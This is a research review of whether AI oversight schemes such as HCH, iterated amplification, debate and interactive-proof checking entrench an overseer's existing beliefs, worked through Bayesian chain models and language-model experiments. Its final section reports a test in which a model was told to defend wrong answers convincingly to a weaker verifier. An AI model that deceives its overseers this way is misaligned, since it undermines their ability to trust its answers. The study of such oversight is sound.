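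Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems, even though hardly anyone tried to claim undeserved credit. People can learn from prices, for example, what others need, which is useful even when everyone has the same goal. Another commenter said that the residents of his shared house had spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules, until they agreed to pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. They already trusted one another to be honest, but the payments saved them a lot of argument. Wei Dai accepted this, but pointed out that detailed and laborious work might not matter much to a tree with unlimited labour.

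Wentworth also expected copies to conceal evidence against their own answers by reflex, even when they meant well, and unlimited labour does less to correct this habit. Suppose 12 leaves each examine one piece of evidence about something the overseer believes. Six pieces double the odds that he is right and six halve them, so his opinion should not change. If the leaves omit half of the unfavourable evidence, the root hears six reports in his favour and three against, and multiplies his odds by 2³, or eight. With 24 leaves, he multiplies them by 64. This is entrenchment, because he becomes more confident as the tree grows although the evidence remains balanced. He can prevent it by asking the leaves who reported nothing what they found.

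One commenter asked whether HCH would do better if its members could run experiments in a laboratory. Wentworth said that would make him much more optimistic, although he thought people's background knowledge already contained far more evidence than any experiment.

### Whether a model can imitate someone learning

The copies in HCH are people, so they can learn until their day ends, but a model that imitates them may not be able to learn even for that long. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, imagines a network like a language model that is trained to predict the moves of another program as that program learns to play an Atari game. The program learns by changing its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a million steps of practice. After training, the network's weights stay fixed. To imitate how the program would go on improving, the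 network would have to reproduce the effects of millions of further weight changes without changing its own weights.

Byrnes thinks language models can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. He doesn't think they can imitate how Joe would change over years spent building a new field. They might manage a few steps of learning from the text they are given, but he expects this to fall far short of what a person can do over a career.

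Byrnes proposes a test that would train a model on text without linear algebra or anything derived from it, and then give the model linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it couldn't answer difficult questions that went beyond the books. The model processes text through a limited number of layers each time it produces a word. It would have to make sense of matrices before it could make sense of eigenvectors, and he doesn't think it has enough layers to do all this again for every word. Nobody had run the test when he wrote.

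A commenter replied that the model could write notes for itself. Its first layers could then read what its last layers had worked out, and training might teach it to write explanations that suited it. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain explanations, and that notes are just more text for the model to read from scratch. He compared this with a person who learns linear algebra over several months and sends her notes back in time to her earlier self, who would still need to spend weeks studying them. If he is right, the copies in HCH would have much the same trouble with one another's notes.

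*Prosaic Continual Learning* is more optimistic about written memory. It argues that a long context and a good store of memories can replace weight changes for most practical purposes, though it presents its proposed training method as an untested sketch. The two positions are compatible if most practical work uses ideas that the model already has. An overseer could recall a fact or a past mistake from a stored note, but may need something closer to what Byrnes calls real continual learning to get a concept that nobody in the system has yet.

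Iterated amplification, however, does change the weights. If the amplified team writes a usable account of matrices, distillation can build that knowledge into the next model, and copies of that model can start work on eigenvectors without learning about matrices first. Byrnes's argument applies to the model between rounds, and leaves open whether the team can keep producing something new for the next model to learn.

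The overseer can also learn between rounds. Someone who supervised the training for two years could study linear algebra in that time and start asking better questions. HCH, as defined, has no overseer who learns this way, so the trained system could move beyond its overseer's original beliefs in a way that HCH could not.

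## 2007 to 2026: repeated training and the pull of the learner's prior

Psychologists have proved that, under some conditions, a sequence of learners who reason by Bayes' rule drifts back to what they all expected beforehand instead of building on what the first of them learned. This is the clearest mathematical case of a repeated process that converges on existing beliefs.

### A chain that returns to its prior

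Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied how languages change when each generation learns from the one before, a process called iterated learning. In their model, the first learner sees some data, chooses a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses it to produce new data. The second learner sees only the new data and does the same for the third. All the learners have the same prior and know how likely each hypothesis is to produce any given data. The hypotheses can be languages, but the paper's proof applies to hypotheses of any kind.

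Suppose there are two hypotheses, h1 and h2, and every learner starts by giving h1 a probability of 0.8 and h2 a probability of 0.2. Each learner passes on one signal. Someone who holds h1 sends h1's signal 90% of the time and h2's signal 10% of the time, and the reverse is true for h2. A learner who receives h1's signal should give h1 a probability of

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.973,

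and one who receives h2's signal should give h1 a probability of

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.308.

The learner then samples, choosing h1 with that probability. If the previous learner held h2, the next one chooses h1 with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or 0.374. If the previous learner held h1, the next one chooses h2 with probability 0.094.

| Generations after a learner who held h2 | Chance of h1 |
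|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.80 |

If a chain starts from h1, the probability that it holds h1 falls toward 0.80. Each chain keeps switching between h1 and h2, staying with h1 for about 11 generations at a time and with h2 for about three.

The proof is short. Suppose one learner holds each hypothesis h with its prior probability, P(h). The data d that this learner produces then appear with the probability P(d) that anyone with the prior would expect. The chance that the next learner chooses h is

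Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h),

where the sum covers all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't cycle, no other distribution does so, and the chain approaches the prior wherever it starts. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the prior affects every learner, while the original data are a single piece of information at the start. The first learner may have had overwhelming evidence for h2, but in this example the influence of the starting point falls by nearly half with each generation.

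Passing on more data slows the convergence but does not change its limit. With five signals per generation, a chain that starts from h2 has a 15% chance of holding h1 after five generations and a 70% chance after 50, and the probability still tends to 80%. If every learner can identify the previous learner's hypothesis without error, however, the chain keeps the hypothesis it started with.

People in such chains have behaved much as the theorem predicts. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants learned a mathematical relationship from the previous participant's answers. The chains settled on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship they started from.

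### Learners who choose the likelier hypothesis

The result changes if learners always choose the more probable hypothesis instead of sampling. With a prior of 0.95 for h1, every learner chooses h1 even after a signal for h2, because 0.95 × 0.1 is greater than 0.05 × 0.9. The chain therefore reaches h1 at the first step and stays there. With a prior of 0.8, each learner chooses the hypothesis the signal favors. The signal is wrong one time in ten whichever hypothesis produced it, so in the long run the chain spends half its time on each.

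| How learners choose | Prior for h1 | Long-run share of h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 0.80 | 80% |
| Sample | 0.95 | 95% |
| Take the likelier | 0.80 | 50% |
| Take the likelier | 0.95 | 100% |

If learners with a prior of 0.8 on h1 receive two signals instead of one, the signals sometimes conflict, and the learners then choose h1 because of their prior. This raises the long-run share of h1 from 50% to 95%. A chain of this kind may therefore exaggerate the prior or largely ignore it, depending on how much data each learner passes on.

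### Language models in a chain

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied the idea to language models that learn from their own output, and added a step in which a test or a judge filters what each learner passes on. They argue that learners that choose the likeliest hypothesis will end up with one that the prior favours, among those the filter allows. Their proof replaces the data each learner sees with an average, so it needs large samples, and it doesn't cover cases like the 50% result above. Their experiments are better evidence than the proof that the prior pulls on real models.

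One experiment used a puzzle about which of five objects turn on a light. Each object could turn it on, leave it off or be undetermined, which gives 243 possible rules. A copy of a model guessed the rule from some examples and wrote new examples for the next copy. Over the generations, the model's probabilities became concentrated almost entirely on a single rule.

To introduce a bias, the researchers then renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment. The sentence was irrelevant to the puzzle, but the models became increasingly confident that the screen left the light off. This happened faster with stronger hints. When the starting examples provided weaker evidence against this conclusion, the chains became almost certain of it at five of the six hint strengths tested.

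To test the filter, the researchers gave the first copy eight examples. In each generation, they had the model revise its rule if it didn't fit those examples. In some runs the model checked its own rule, and in others a separate program did.

| Check in each generation | Examples explained at the end by GPT-3.5 (older version) | By Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 of 8 | 6.4 of 8 |
| By the model | 7.0 of 8 | 7.0 of 8 |
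| By a separate program | 7.7 of 8 | 7.5 of 8 |

Both checks used the original examples, so these chains no longer depended only on what the previous copy had written. The quality of the check also mattered. In this test, where the planted bias was correct, Claude found the intended rule in 30% of runs without a check, 15% when it did the checking itself, and 50% when the separate program did.

In another experiment, a model invented acronyms after seeing 20 examples, of which 10% to 50% were common words. Each later generation learned from the previous generation's acronyms. Models tend to choose common words, and after several generations these made up 44% to 98% of the acronyms. When the researchers passed on only uncommon words, the share of common words ended between 22% and 50%, fairly close to where it had started.

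Ren and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers, using another language model to choose the more helpful ones. The answers became much longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth without making the answers much less helpful, but too strong an instruction made them worse. The setup resembles approval training, but the result doesn't show how much of the growth came from the learner's habits and how much from the judge's preferences. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that some hidden biases grow too, and nobody can design a filter for those until someone notices them.

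Guo and colleagues later retrained two seven-billion-parameter models over ten generations. Each generation started from the same base model and learned from 50,000 passages that the previous one had written. They measured how systematically sentence structure reflected meaning. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages didn't prevent the fall, but keeping the 70% that scored best on tests of how well they conveyed information prevented it. The study measures language rather than beliefs, but it also suggests that a chain needs an informative filter.

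### When the end of the chain isn't a belief

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows why it can be a mistake to treat whatever a chain settles on as the model's prior. Cui and Yu told a model how many of ten coin tosses had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 tosses. They used the prediction as the coin's bias, simulated ten more tosses, and asked again.

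Suppose the model repeats the proportion it has seen. If it sees seven heads in ten tosses, it predicts a 70% chance of heads. At that rate, the next ten tosses might produce eight heads or six, and the number of heads wanders until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. A chain that starts at seven heads has a 70% chance of ending with a coin that always lands heads and a 30% chance of ending with one that always lands tails. This can happen even if the model never assigned a high probability to either kind of coin.

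GPT-4o mini behaved nearly this way, and the end of each chain depended on its starting point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to a fair coin from every starting point, as the theorem predicts for a model that expects coins to be fair. When asked how long a person of a given age would live, all the models settled on much the same answers wherever they started. The theorem may therefore describe a model on one question but not on another. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found similar variety when models repeatedly rephrased or translated a sentence. Some chains settled into a small set of recurring sentences, and others kept producing new ones.

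### Whether the theorem covers iterated amplification

Iterated amplification looks like one of these chains, because each model learns from answers that the previous model helped to produce. But it departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways. This comparison is inferred from those assumptions, and Griffiths and Kalish do not make it themselves.

The prior in the theorem belongs to the learner, which in iterated amplification is the trained model. Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including knowledge from elsewhere and limits on memory. A language model's prior would therefore include what it learned in earlier training. Suppose the overseer thinks that switching doors makes no difference in the Monty Hall problem, but the model's earlier training favours switching. If the model only relearned its own answers, it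 would drift from the overseer's belief towards the correct one. The theorem predicts mirroring only if the model and the overseer were already inclined to believe the same thing.

It applies more directly to copies of the overseer who pass notes down a line, as in Kosoy's proposal, because those learners do have his prior. Even there, the outcome depends on how reliably the notes convey what the writer found. If the error rate in the example were 0.1% instead of 10%, the influence of the starting point would take about 110 generations to halve. A proof that each copy can check might survive for a very long time, while the copies' existing beliefs would soon replace an impression that the writer can't fully explain.

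The overseer also takes part in every round, and his prior may differ from the model's. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found in simulations that when a chain includes learners with different biases, those with the strongest biases have a disproportionate effect on the outcome. For example, suppose the model gives h1 and h2 even odds, the overseer gives h1 a probability of 99%, and they take turns learning from a single signal. In the long run, the model chooses h1 81% of the time and the overseer 98%. An overseer with a strong prior can therefore pull a model with no initial preference most of the way to his own belief.

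But an overseer in iterated amplification reworks the answer in every round as well as learning from it. The model then learns from the results, usually from far more than one example. In the two-hypothesis case, five signals from someone who holds h2 will lead a learner with a prior of 0.8 for h1 to choose h2 97% of the time. With that much data, the overseer's method determines what the model learns, and the model's prior has little effect. As in the Monty Hall trees, that method may correct his mistake or preserve it. Neither outcome follows from the theorem, because it has no step where anyone reconsiders the data.

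Existing beliefs could also become more persistent because each round of iterated amplification usually starts from the last model. The theorem assumes instead that every learner starts again from the same prior, as the models in the study by Guo and colleagues did. Suppose a learner keeps its updated probabilities and treats its own signals as new evidence, starting with a probability of 0.8 for h1. Its signal has a 74% chance of favouring h1, which raises that probability to 0.973, and a 26% chance of favouring h2, which lowers it to 0.308. The average is still 0.8, but repeating the process drives the learner towards certainty. It becomes almost certain of h1 in 80% of runs and of h2 in the other 20%, although it has learned nothing about the world.

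The first of these outcomes is entrenchment. The overseer can interrupt it by working out the answer independently, but he may make it worse if he only approves answers that sound right to him.

### Fresh observations and double counting

New evidence changes the result even if the learners keep their prior and nobody reworks the data. Suppose h2 is true, and each learner now receives some signals from the world in addition to the previous learner's signal. The signals from the world favour h2 90% of the time.

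| New observations per learner | Long-run chance of believing h1, which is false |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One | 43% |
| Five | 2% |

A learner with one new observation and no predecessor would do slightly better than the chain, with a 37% chance of believing h1. The previous learner's signal partly reflects their shared prior, so a learner who treats the signal as independent evidence counts that prior twice.

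Questions can themselves be evidence if learners have expectations about what they will be asked. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, showed that when a hypothesis implies that some events are more common than others, the chain settles on a mixture of the prior and what the world is like. They tested this with chains of 20 people who learned made-up words for squares that differed in size and brightness. The words came to distinguish large squares from small ones when the sizes fell into two clusters, and dark from light when the shades did. Each condition had only two chains, but all four fitted the prediction.

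*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could gather evidence more directly. People in chains of eight played unfamiliar video games, with two lives per person, and each left a message for the next player. The chains improved almost as quickly as individuals who had unlimited lives. Each player could test the previous player's conclusions as well as read them.

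New evidence may still fail to correct a belief if people and models keep passing the belief back and forth. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of users who estimate a quantity with help from an AI adviser. The users make new observations at every step. The adviser combines their opinions and reports the result, which they treat as independent evidence even though it contains their own earlier opinions.

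Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ how much weight the adviser gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ how much weight each user gives to the adviser's. A weight of one means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group becomes certain of an estimate that is almost surely not the true value. Each trip from the users to the adviser and back multiplies the weight of an old observation by roughly this product. At 1.1, an observation counts for over a hundred times its original weight after 50 trips, so new observations can't catch up. If the product is below one, the group converges on the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to pass the threshold.

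The theorem counts any estimate that isn't exactly right as "false", so the result may be less serious than it sounds. If the users' observations are unbiased and independent, 100 users will typically settle on a value that is off by at most a tenth of the noise in one observation. The more serious problem is that they become certain too early and can't correct a mistake that affected all their early observations.

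Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents who discussed controversial questions through a shared authority. Over 200 rounds, the agents converged on a confident view on one side or the other, rather than on the average of their initial beliefs. On one topic, their average position moved from about the middle of the scale to 0.9. The agents received no new evidence, so the simulation didn't test the main claim of the mathematical model.

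Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. In a set of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward at each of three model version changes. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, only two of six tests found a statistically significant effect of new versions. The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know what caused the drops. A loss of variety doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became false or harder to change.

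The same formula can describe an overseer who consults copies of a model that learned from him. With one copy, the product exceeds one only if the overseer or the copy gives the other's opinion more than its stated weight. With 100 copies that he counts as separate witnesses, weights just above 0.1 would again be enough to push the product above one. He can avoid this by counting their shared opinion once, but he also has to subtract whatever part of it came from him.

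## 2023 to 2026: whether further reasoning moves a language model off its first answer

Nobody can build HCH, but researchers can compare a language model's answers to a question before and after it consults itself, its copies or a rival. Several groups have run such tests since 2023, though not all of them recorded the first answer to each question.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

The set-up most like a small HCH tree comes from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). A model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 split a question into subquestions. It answered each one in a separate context, where it couldn't see the original question or the other subquestions, and then used the subanswers to answer the original question.

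The researchers compared this with four other methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They then repeated the test with an added sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer and asked what the model thought.

| Method | Accuracy | Points lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly, without examples | 72.8% | 34.1 |
| Answer directly, after seeing examples | 79.7% | 16.6 |
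| Reason step by step | 86.0% | 21.3 |
| Answer subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 |
| Answer subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 |

Splitting the question did not by itself protect the model from the user's suggestion. Among the four methods that gave the model examples, it lost the most accuracy when it could see the suggestion while working through the subquestions, and the least when it answered them without seeing the suggestion. It still lost 9.2 points in the second case, which is unsurprising because the suggestion could still affect which subquestions it asked and how it combined the answers. The human at the root of HCH can let his own opinion influence the result in the same two ways.

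A separate context hides an opinion written into the question, but not a belief the model acquired in training, since every copy has that belief. TruthfulQA, one of the four sets of questions, tests questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. On this set, separate subquestions raised accuracy from 74.7% to 75.3% compared with answering directly after examples, a gain of only two correct answers out of 300. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the gain was six points. This is slight evidence, from one model, that separate contexts help more with complicated questions than with misconceptions.

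Answering subquestions in separate contexts can also make a model look independent of the user when the subquestions simply leave out the user's views. In another test, users described themselves and their views before asking a related question. The model disagreed with them 14.7% of the time when it used separate contexts and 4.7% when it reasoned step by step, while a model that ignored the user's views would have disagreed about half the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought this omission, rather than an attempt by the model to be independent, probably explained the difference between the two methods.

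### Why a rational reasoner expects no net change

Two studies from 2025 rely on martingales, which are quantities whose expected next value is their present value. A gambler's money is a martingale if every bet is fair. He may win or lose a lot, but he always expects to have as much after the next bet as he has now.

A rational person's own probability behaves the same way. Suppose the overseer gives a 30% probability to the claim that switching doors helps. He is about to see a test that comes out in favour of the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. He should expect a favourable result with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, which would raise his belief to about 63%. An unfavourable result would lower it to about 10%. His expected belief after the test is therefore

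0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 ≈ 0.30.

If he expected the test to leave him more confident on average, he should already be more confident.

The overseer in this example is certain to change his mind by a large amount but can't predict in which direction, so an expected change of zero isn't evidence of mirroring. A system that mirrored him would stay at 30% whatever the test showed.

Somebody who knows that switching does help would instead expect the overseer's belief after the test to average 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 52%. Useful evidence should therefore raise the average belief in the *right* answer, which a researcher with an answer key can measure. If that average stays flat, the process hasn't helped people find the truth, even if they often changed their minds.

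### Debate among copies

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied this second kind of average in *Debate or Vote*. In the debates they examined, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again. After the last round, the copies vote.

In the mathematical model, each copy keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. For each answer it sees from another copy, it adds one to that answer's count. Choi and colleagues proved that a copy's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round if the copies it listens to have, on average, the same belief as it does.

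Suppose there are two possible answers and five copies, each with a count of 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one. Each copy has a 40% chance of answering correctly. On average, two of the five answers will be right, which makes the counts 4 and 6 and leaves the chance at 40%, but exactly two are right only about a third of the time. If all five are right, the chance rises to 70%, and if none is, it falls to 20%. The copies can therefore move a long way from their first answers, but on average the moves towards the right answer and away from it cancel out.

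The proof assumes that the copies count answers and ignore the reasons for them. It leaves out the case defenders of HCH care about most, in which a copy reads an argument, such as the table for the Monty Hall problem, and sees that it is right. Only experiments can show whether real models respond to arguments this way.

Choi and colleagues tested two small models on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. The debates described below are the ones in which every copy saw all the others' responses.

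| Method | Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five copies without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting produced all of the improvement here, and debate undid some of it. This could be partly because debate made the copies' answers less independent, and a vote adds nothing once every copy gives the same answer.

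But in some tests the debates did more harm than that. On arithmetic problems, Qwen's accuracy was 81% with a single copy, 99% with a simple vote among copies, and 67% after five rounds of debate. The copies must have talked one another out of some correct answers. Even so, Choi and colleagues describe the copies' average accuracy as essentially flat over the rounds, as their theorem predicts.

They also tried to make the copies keep correct answers. In one version, once a copy gave the right answer, it could no longer change it. That raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%. The method requires an answer key, and some of the gain is luck, because a copy that keeps guessing will often hit the right option eventually. Another version, which needed no key, let copies keep any answer that matched the majority. It reached 75%, better than ordinary debate but no better than voting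 at the start. It would also protect any mistake that most copies shared.

### Whether the first belief predicts the change

A rational reasoner can't predict the direction in which further thought will move its belief. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test for entrenchment. They collected a model's first and later beliefs on many questions and fitted a straight line:

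change in belief = a + M × first belief.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. If it is positive, further reasoning tends to raise the model's probabilities for claims it first rated likely and lower them for claims it first rated unlikely.

The scores are small, but they apply to a single step of reasoning. Suppose M is 0.037, the average for models reasoning alone about forecasting questions, and each step moves beliefs away from 50%. After ten steps, without the model learning anything new, an initial belief of 80% would grow to about 93%, and one of 20% would shrink to about 7%.

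He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, questions from an online forum where people invite strangers to change their views, and judgments of whether a conference should accept a paper, based on its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned alone or debated a clone that took the opposite side. Each model ran with three different system prompts, which gave 18 scores for each combination of question type and reasoning method.

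| Questions | Significant drift towards the first belief, reasoning alone | Same, debating with a clone |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Disputed opinions | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Conference papers | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

When the models debated a clone, their forecasts no longer showed clear drift, but their judgments of papers still did. Telling the models to be critical of their own opinions barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

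This is the most direct evidence of entrenchment in language models so far, but a positive score may instead mean that the model's first answer was too cautious. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60% to each claim in a group of which 80% are true, and 40% to each claim in a group of which 20% are true. After further reasoning, it gives 80% to the claims in the first group and 20% to those in the second. Its first belief predicts the change perfectly, and the score is 2, which is very high, yet its final probabilities match the share of true claims in each group. A positive score proves that something was wrong with the first belief or the later one, but finding out which requires the correct answers.

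He and colleagues had those answers for the forecasts. Larger scores were associated with larger errors, and a model reasoning alone with a score of about 0.04 typically did worse than it would have by answering 50% to every question. This supports their reading, at least for forecasts. They found no such relationship for the conference papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

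The measurement also has a weakness, because the probabilities came from a second model, usually GPT-4o, instead of the models' own statements of confidence. The second model read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step, and it was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer. Some of the drift may therefore come from the second model. Random errors in its estimates can't explain the result, because an estimate that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, which would reduce the score.

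He et al. also studied only how models reason about information they already have. A model that drifts towards its first belief under those conditions might still give it up when given new evidence.

### Judges who know less than the debaters

People and models change their answers when they hear arguments from somebody better informed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave two strong models information that a judge lacked and had each argue for a different answer. The debate raised the share of correct answers from 48% to 76% when weaker models were the judges, and from 60% to 88% when people were. Optimising the debaters for persuasiveness, without using the correct answers, made the judges even more accurate.

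A judge with two options who is right 48% of the time is guessing, so the experiment shows that debate can inform judges who don't know the answer. It leaves open whether debate can change a firmly held belief. The debaters also had new facts to pass on, but the copies in an isolated HCH would have none.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. When the consultant was randomly assigned the right or wrong answer, judges were more accurate with debate on every task. This shows the value of having an opponent, but it is weak evidence that debate improves on a judge's first answer, because a consultant who argues for a falsehood half the time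 could easily leave the judge worse off than no help at all.

An earlier experiment did use people's unaided answers as the comparison. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let participants chat with an unreliable model before answering. The participants did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the model alone, so they can't simply have kept their first answers or copied the model's. As in the debates, though, they were consulting something whose knowledge differed from their own.

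### Accepting a claim because it passed checks

An overseer who judges an argument by whether it convinces him will bring his existing beliefs to every step. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose a rule for accepting claims that doesn't refer to those beliefs. The rule borrows from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier tests a claim by questioning a much more powerful prover.

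In the main example, a model's output states that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. He then picks requirements at random and checks them against the records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a fault, regardless of the model's output.

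Let q be the most often that a check, done correctly, can pass a false claim, and let c be the least often that the person does it correctly. The check as he actually performs it then passes a false claim with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The score starts at 1. Every passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a failed check ends the review. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk he will take of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything he has asked.

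If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20. When each check passes a false claim about half the time, five passes are enough. In an example of multiplying matrices, five such checks would accept a false result at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. Redoing the whole calculation once would accept a false result up to 6.2% of the time, because the person might make a mistake. These figures depend on assumptions about how reliably people perform each check, and nobody has measured that reliability.

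The overseer's first opinion doesn't affect when he must accept a claim, though it still affects how likely he should think the claim is. Passing the five checks multiplies the odds on the claim by at least 0.91/0.033, or about 28. If he started at 1%, he should now be at about 22%, so he would be accepting a claim he still thought was probably false. Ten checks of the same quality would take him to about 89%.

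The rule suits claims that a person can test thoroughly with little effort. If a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser performs 90% of his checks correctly, he needs more than 300 passed checks to meet the 5% target. The chance of doing 300 checks without a mistake is about 1 in 50 trillion, so the theorem gives almost no assurance that he would ever accept a true claim. A single flaw among many steps causes the same problem in obfuscated arguments.

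The method also can't correct for a mistaken belief that distorts the checks themselves. If the belief makes the overseer misjudge a certain kind of check every time, c is zero for that check, so q̄ is 1 and passing it should add nothing to the score. But he would have to know about the problem to set c correctly. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments from their guarantees, along with any other question without a usable test of truth.

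### First answers under challenge

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues used records of one model challenging another, with no human participants. The records came from a procedure that *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes. A prover answers a multiple-choice question and defends its answer. A verifier can accept it, reject it or demand more support, and the prover may revise its answer at any time. The verifier decides for itself when to accept, without the checks and threshold that the theorem requires.

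*Trust but Verify* treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. A revision counts as a sign that the prover was unsure. This may be sensible for deciding which answers to trust, but it means the procedure never assigns high confidence to a conclusion the prover at first rejected.

The records include the first answer, so readers can see how the challenges affected it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is harder still. The final totals below are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures.

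| Questions | Prover and verifier | First answers right | Final answers right | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 151 of 198 | 147 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 153 of 198 | 154 | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 190 of 198 | 187 | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
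| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 96 of 513 | 103 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 215 of 513 | 234 | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

On GPQA, the first two verifiers were good at withholding approval from wrong answers, but the number of right answers hardly changed. Either the provers rarely changed their first answers, or they gave up right ones about as often as wrong ones. The largest improvement was on HLE, where GPT-5.5's wrong answers fell from 298 to 279.

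The value of approval also depended on the verifier. On HLE, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones, so its approval was no reason to believe an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the hardest claims and so challenged only those it partly understood.

They also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, and 9% when the instructions also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep its defence convincing. This difference could easily be due to chance. Haiku's challenges exposed most of the false defences, but Sonnet did not switch to the correct answer in any of the 396 runs.
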